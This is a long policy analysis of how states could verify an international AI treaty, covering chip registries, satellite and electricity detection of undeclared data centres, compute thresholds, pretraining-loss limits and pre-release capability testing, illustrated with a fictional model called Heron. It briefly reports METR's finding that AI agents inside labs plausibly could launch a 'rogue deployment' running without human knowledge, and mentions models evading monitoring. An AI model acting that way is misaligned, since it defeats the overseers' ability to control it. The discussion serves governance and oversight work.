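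In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. Repeated runs of several models matched exactly when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. Most of these details rarely change, so the operator would only have to log one extra number each time the model processes a group of requests. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which the order of additions is unpredictable. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, which could mean inspectors don't have to trust the operator's kind of chip. This would be practical only for tiny samples, since an expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as using them.

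According to *DiFR* (2025), exact comparison works when the model, software and chip stay fixed, but inspectors will still need statistical comparisons for services that mix many kinds of chips and software. A treaty could reduce this need by requiring operators to record their set-up for each job. Companies that change their software every week might find this burdensome.

Cankaya's experiments covered models answering requests, whereas a compute threshold mainly concerns training. To make training checkable, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would repeat the calculations between two of those copies. Ansari thinks this still needs fundamental research, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to recognise fabricated records. Heron's ten weeks of training would therefore be harder to confirm than the answers it later gave to customers.

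### Searching for data centres that nobody declared

A registry of new chips does not cover those that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, still 125 times as many as Heron needed.

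A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch has located the data centres for just 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, though it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. Inspectors examine ordinary and infrared images for buildings that give off a lot of heat and have unusually large cooling equipment. States could do this now without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart rate it as highly feasible within a year, but doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. The images are therefore mostly useful for identifying sites to visit.

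Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres with computing capacity equivalent to at least about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts. Detection becomes much less reliable below this threshold, because the cooling equipment starts to resemble that of a hospital or hotel.

This floor is based on a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are very little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But their estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, they cannot rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think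 the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The floor matters more when a treaty's compute threshold is low. At 40% of full speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would need years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves inspectors plenty of time. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ in three days. Heron's cluster, with 8,000 chips, is slightly below the floor, so if Arden had not declared it, Boreal might never have seen it from space.

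Inspectors could also look for data centres in electricity records, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most offices and shops use less at night. Electricity companies already have the figures, though a state would have to let inspectors see them. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern, so a suspicious record is again only a reason to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000.

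Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the registry captures every new chip, states need to find hidden chips only when the treaty begins, because any secret stock would age after that without growing.

### Asking the people who work there

Employees may know about violations that sensors have missed. In the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would regularly meet staff in person, show them some of their employer's declarations in confidence and ask whether these are true. Staff could report anonymously and might receive a reward. In formal interviews, inspectors would instead look for contradictions between different people's accounts. To protect company secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask.

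These methods need no new technology, and many people could have something to report. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could involve only a few trusted people in a violation, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people need to know.

States would also use their own intelligence services, with or without a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other governments may have no way to check such evidence.

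Baker and colleagues think that all their questions about compliance could, in principle, be answered through whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence alone, without the technical methods. Harack and colleagues consider methods that depend on staff too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful because states can set them up quickly. Harack and colleagues' caution seems justified, at least where a government can threaten its own employees.

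### How soon the tools could be ready

Harack and colleagues and Ansari both tried to estimate when states could rely on these checks. Harack and colleagues are optimistic that states could verify rules for data centres after five years of serious effort, but say that they could not do so today. Ansari is more pessimistic and finds that the techniques a treaty needs most are also the least mature.

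| Technique | Harack and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and interviews | Comparatively quick to set up | Inspections ready now; interviews not rated |
| Security features already on chips | Rapid introduction possible for an important share of chips | Research needed before a treaty could rely on them |
| Separate monitoring devices | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Research needed for a secure processor attached to the chip; network taps not rated separately |
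| New features built into chips | Several years | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely |

The researchers agree that new chip features would take years, but disagree most clearly about the features chips already have. Harack and colleagues see confidential computing as a possible quick start because it is already on sale, although they want more research on whether it can resist very skilled attackers. Ansari gives more weight to its record of security failures and its limits when work is spread across many chips. Baker and colleagues' evidence supports Ansari's view, at least where the opponent is a government with physical control of the chips.

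The sources disagree about separate devices partly because they count different things. Harack and colleagues include simple equipment such as sensors and network taps, which manufacturers can make with older and more widely available technology. Ansari rates a much more ambitious design, in which a guarded processor supervises everything that enters or leaves an AI chip. A working network tap may take only a few months to build, but equipping the world's data centres would be a much larger task. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks could require a device for every AI chip, or millions in total, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about how much it would cost to use taps on a large scale and how long it would take.

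The estimates also start from different assumptions. Ansari rates what engineers have publicly demonstrated and takes the more cautious view where sources conflict. Harack and colleagues ask what states could achieve with a serious effort, and say that without political will most AI computing will remain unverifiable. Ansari worries that even a serious effort could come too late, because the registry and other hardware controls depend on a handful of companies making the chips, and China is investing heavily to end its reliance on those companies.

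States could shorten the wait by accepting less than perfect security. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, which is also how nuclear inspectors use seals. This would be enough for a treaty that can tolerate weeks between a violation and its discovery. But under the MIRI agreement's ceiling, a hidden data centre could finish a prohibited training run long before inspectors checked the seals.

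## Setting the compute threshold and revising it as algorithms improve

Inspectors who can measure a training run's compute still need a threshold above which the run triggers scrutiny. That threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with less compute or catch a harmless one trained with more. Lowering it reduces the misses but catches more harmless models. States have to choose a balance between these errors and keep revising the threshold, because algorithmic progress steadily lowers the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

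### Two kinds of error

In 2024 Heim and Koessler accepted both errors for the sake of a first filter that is easy to apply. Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argued that year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support such thresholds.

Hooker's evidence included new small models that beat older ones many times their size. The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B, from 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama was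 the better model with a fifth of the compute, but a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered only Falcon.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had linked that figure to catastrophic risk, and that the bill's supporters meant it only as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

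By 2026, small versions were no longer the only models below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of that year's Claude models were below it too. According to backslashN on LessWrong, many took considerably less compute, and the totals include reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov supposed that another Anthropic model, Fable 5.0, needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since would cut that to about a third. A developer would then still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2, so the strongest models would still be at or above the threshold.

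Hooker's criticism has therefore proved largely right about a threshold of 10²⁶. It is weaker against a threshold of 10²⁵, which is somewhat below the compute used for today's best models, but that margin will last only while the methods stay the same.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes C FLOP to reach today would take C/6ᵗ FLOP after t years. The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, 2026) cites estimates between threefold and sixtyfold a year.

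The following is an illustrative calculation, not a published forecast. Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, about as many as satellites can reliably find. Each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and the state runs them at 40% of that for 100 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today is out of reach by a factor of 2.9. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the capability will come within reach in about seven months. This would take nearly a year at threefold yearly gains and about three months at sixtyfold.

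The next table carries the same assumptions forward, still for a 100-day run at 40% of full speed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gains | H100s needed | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

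Training Heron took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold at which Arden and Boreal begin scrutinizing models. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, another company could train an equally capable model just below the threshold less than five months later, and no treaty rule would require anyone to test it.

Lowering the threshold helps only in data centres that inspectors already monitor. Barnett describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip outside those data centres can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot unlearn a method.

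These calculations assume that the hidden cluster's owner knows the best methods. Companies guard those methods, so a secret project may be a year or more behind, and it would also need skilled staff. But a treaty could remove some of that protection. backslashN points out that *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, makes algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than the scenario assumed, publishing the methods would also help the owner of any cluster the inspectors had missed. Another contributor to the discussion concluded that a pause under such a plan would have to be shorter.

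### Lowering the threshold or counting more

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. To keep up with sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 5 × 10²³ within three years. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of that size costs a little over $300,000, which many start-ups and some university groups can afford. Most of their models would be harmless, but testers would still have to spend time on them. States would also have to decide what to do about models that developers had legally released without testing but that exceed the new threshold.

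Some critics want the threshold to rise over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the most common complaint about SB 1047 was that computing would get cheaper until ordinary models crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a condition like this raises the effective threshold while better algorithms give regulators a reason to lower it.

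Whether the threshold should rise with the industry depends on the danger. If a model is worrying mainly because it is ahead of everyone's defences, a rising threshold makes sense, because even the best hacking model matters less once defenders have a better one. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, which is about as dangerous two years later, when many more people can afford to train one.

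A treaty could also keep the same threshold but count more of the computation towards it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 99% of training compute, but that by 2025 observers put later training, including reinforcement learning, at 10% to 20%. Leaving out this later training would give developers an obvious way round the rule. But counting it has a limited effect, because Anthropic's figures already include it and most of the company's models still came in under 10²⁶ FLOP.

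Deciding which computation counts toward the threshold is complicated. Developers use other models to generate training data, and a treaty's drafters must decide whether to count that work. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some computation happens twice. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case, a covered model helps discover a far more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a successor below the threshold. They ask whether the successor should be covered too. They think such questions can be answered, but expect governments to answer them differently. A developer could exploit those differences to stay just under a threshold, and regulators would have to audit its training records closely to detect this.

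Inference is harder to include. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they run for longer, so a model's training compute understates what it can do for a user with plenty of chips. But if a treaty added all inference to the total, a harmless but popular chatbot would cross the threshold. A limit on the compute spent on a single task would address the problem more directly, but it would be much harder to check. Barnett thinks the problem would be smaller if dangerous results require very long runs, because people may then only be able to produce them on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

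### Thresholds that follow the frontier or the company

Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. For example, a treaty might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The parties would not have to renegotiate the number, and the inspectors' workload would stay roughly constant.

A relative rule requires states to know how much compute the leading companies use, and outsiders have been badly wrong about this. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but considered figures about a quarter as large after the company's disclosure. The rule also compares a model with the leading one regardless of how dangerous either is. If the leading company trained a model with ten times more compute, the threshold would rise tenfold and exempt models that had been under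 scrutiny the day before.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop model-level triggers and regulate large developers instead. Once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount, the rules would cover all its activities. They estimate that five to ten American firms train frontier models. A small but capable model like o1-mini would no longer escape regulation, because its maker would be covered regardless of the model's total compute. Regulators could also look at company-wide practices, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

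Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses a spending threshold instead of a compute threshold. It would apply to anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

A company-level trigger works best where developers are few, rich and private. It misses a small firm that makes a large algorithmic advance, a case that becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. It is also harder to apply in a treaty than in domestic law, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its government may keep its budget secret. Boreal would find it harder to audit the spending of Arden's defence ministry than to count chips in a building. Company-level triggers therefore seem a useful addition to a compute threshold, especially for Arden's own regulator, but a poor replacement for it in a treaty between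 rivals.

### Compute triggers in European and American law

The EU's AI Act addresses both errors. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that unusual features make its model safe, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results and number of users. It can amend the threshold without new legislation, though the European Parliament and member states may object. The Act's preamble also settles one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions by counting the computation used to generate artificial data.

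California followed SB 1047 with a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer, but the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the National Law Review.

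Kaplan's figures show a gap in this arrangement. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under the law. Anthropic could therefore be a frontier developer because of one large model and not have to publish a report for most of its others. California's legislators foresaw a similar problem. The act, which the ETO AGORA database reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

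No California official can change the threshold without legislation. An early version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but a California State Assembly analysis records that legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If legislators then took a year to act, the compute needed for a given capability would fall sixfold in that time, by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

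The California Department of Technology must also recommend definitions that fit developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. This could justify raising the threshold as easily as lowering it. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations that would rely less on a company's size. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals, and the 10²⁶ threshold is still the law.

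New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's because all three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training, so an error in the threshold would do less harm than it would in a treaty that imposed a pause. The EU's arrangement is the better model for such a treaty, although Arden and Boreal would have to trust an international body with the discretion that EU members give the Commission. Without that trust, either could block a revision that hurt its own companies.

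### Limits on pretraining loss

Another option is to measure how much a model has learned, regardless of how much compute it used. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using pretraining loss for this. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text it had never seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

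OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Under his plan, developers would cross each agreed limit only after a specific advance in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

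Pretraining loss is attractive as a treaty limit because it reflects improvements in pretraining from both more chips and better algorithms. Those improvements can also come very suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, so states would have little time to agree on what to do at the limit.

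Kaplan raised three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out with the figures. The first is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The gap is wider among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
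|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores well below o3. Radar Digital notes that the index scores came from tests with different set-ups, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

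Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the test. Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would fix that distortion, but each company also uses its own private code as the test. Inspectors would need a shared text that no developer had trained on, and a way to run it on models whose parameters they are not allowed to copy.

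The third objection concerns incentives. If a treaty capped pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan warns that this may be the more dangerous route. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train. The first model after the limit was lifted might then be a much bigger jump.

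Another drawback of using loss as a treaty's first filter is that it can only be measured once training has begun, whereas a developer can declare compute beforehand. Loss could still be a useful second check during a declared run. If the loss on Heron's model fell much faster than its compute would suggest, Arden's authority would learn that the company had a more efficient method, and the authority could test the model early. Kaplan would track several things together, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Most of these can only be measured through capability evaluations.

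## How capability tests decide permission

Heron, the fictional model in the earlier example, crossed the compute threshold, so Arden's AI safety institute must test it before the company can release it. The institute has to choose which abilities to test for and what level of each is too high. It needs access to the model, the skill to draw out its full abilities, and a way to score its performance. Someone then has to use the scores to decide whether to allow the release, allow it with conditions, or refuse it.

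### Choosing the ability and the level

Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of abilities that worry researchers, including cyberattack, persuasion, acquiring weapons, developing AI and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). A treaty would probably begin with cyberattack, biological weapons and automated AI research, because testers already have some experience measuring them.

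It is harder to define how much of an ability is dangerous than to name the ability. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A company can interpret those words for itself, but Arden and Boreal would have to agree beforehand how many systems are "many" and which defences make a system "well-defended". Otherwise, each would read the definition in favour of its own companies.

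For AI research, the level could be a number, such as how much AI speeds up the work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than double. But a laboratory can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, so testers have to isolate AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists what counts as AI-driven self-improvement among the questions that regulators still have to answer.

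### Access and elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, before its release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's help with hacking. Testing the model this way shows what someone could do with a stolen copy or after getting round the safeguards. A test with the safeguards on shows what ordinary customers can do. Arden's institute would need both kinds of test for Heron, since the company wants to serve the public but also has to protect the parameters.

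Evaluating automated AI research requires a different kind of access because the evidence is spread across the company. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

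Once testers have access, elicitation determines how much they find. In an earlier test, AISI had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and plotted the models' progress against tokens used, so readers can judge whether a model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens. The Decoder reported that AISI also warned that its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it had not tuned the tests for them.

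A tester's budget may be smaller than an attacker's. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. An attacker using DeepSeek could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude, so even with a low success rate, one of them might succeed.

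### Scoring a break-in

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are a clear recent example of a capability test. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a deliberate way in for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover an attack the designers had not planned, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

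| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures are strong evidence of ability. If all 12 attempts succeed, the true success rate is very likely above 75%. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also reports that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, both of which made the task easier than a real attack. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, although that rating concerns real systems.

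OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, while its successors solved Zero Energy every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. A treaty triggered only by success on Zero Energy would have provided little warning, so testers also need to score partial progress, as AISI did by counting the steps each model completed.

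Testing a model only a few times can understate its capability. If a model succeeds three times in ten, as Mythos Preview did, a tester who stops after three attempts has about a one in three chance of seeing only failures. Even ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

### Scoring an acceleration

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had to work from less direct evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the main measurement came from Anthropic's own index, which combines many test scores. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

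Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this drop might have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it.

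If a treaty required extra controls once AI doubled the speed of research, Arden's authority could not be sure whether a company in Anthropic's position had reached that threshold. METR's interval for the index includes values below and above two, and only part of the acceleration comes from AI. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report put the central estimate just below two but called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

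In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Risks can be low even after a model crosses an early warning threshold, because the threshold is supposed to come before serious danger. A treaty would have to state whether its own threshold marks early warning or serious danger.

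### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. An inconclusive test blocks Heron if the company must prove safety, but not if Arden's authority must prove danger.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress. The bill puts the burden on the government, which could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

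Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), only a federal judge could then halt the model.

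Suppose the government used such a law against GPT-6.2 Astra. It could show a judge that the model broke into a well-protected network 12 times out of 12. OpenAI could answer that the public gets the model with safeguards on, that Zero Energy had no defenders, and that nobody has shown that an attack is imminent. The judge might well side with OpenAI. If OpenAI instead had to prove safety, it would need evidence that its safeguards hold and that thieves cannot steal the parameters.

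*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and may make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies that it had promoted openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, the company agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws that the bill would override. That revision would not change who bears the burden of proof.

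The draft protects developers from officials who would block a model on a vague suspicion. But imminent risk is a very demanding standard for a test done before release, when nobody has had a chance to misuse the model. The standard is better suited to a court considering an emergency order than to an institute deciding whether to permit a release.

OpenAI's practice suggests a compromise. While it was still assessing Astra, early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. A treaty could likewise let regulators impose conditions, such as vetting customers or keeping the parameters secret, when testers are unsure, and refuse permission only when tests clearly demonstrate danger. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which has no rule for testers who are unsure, could adopt this approach.

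A developer might also refuse to give testers access. Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, a company with a dangerous model would be better off refusing the test than failing it.

The authority also has to decide when a company needs permission. AISI published its Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Under a treaty, that would be too late. Even a decision before public release may come too late, because companies use their strongest models internally first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without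 human knowledge. A treaty meant to prevent loss of control would therefore have to require permission before internal use.

### Whether testers examined the right model

Boreal has to know that Arden's institute ran the agreed test on Heron before it can rely on the result. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this requires that testers have the correct model and that the process protect both sides' secrets.

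A dishonest company could submit a weakened version of Heron for testing and then sell the full one. To prevent this, inspectors could compute a hash of the parameters during the test and compare it with the hash of the model that later serves customers. Any change to the parameters would change the hash, so inspectors would at least know that the model was different. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules on AI require the same first step, establishing which models, data and code the operator used. The records that inspectors collect to check training compute would therefore also help them check evaluations.

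The test is often as secret as the model. If the company sees the questions, it can train Heron on them. If Boreal contributes questions about biological weapons, Arden may learn what Boreal's experts know. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing for the test, so that the chips run only code both sides have approved. Until chips are secure enough for that, the two states would have to test in a building they both guard or rely on testers they both trust.

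### Whether the result means what it seems to

A genuine test result may still be misleading. Baker and colleagues say that even if states verify that a model scored below an agreed level, someone must separately show that the level addresses the original concern.

This gap can be wide in biology. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, which is why Righetti wanted a trial with novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

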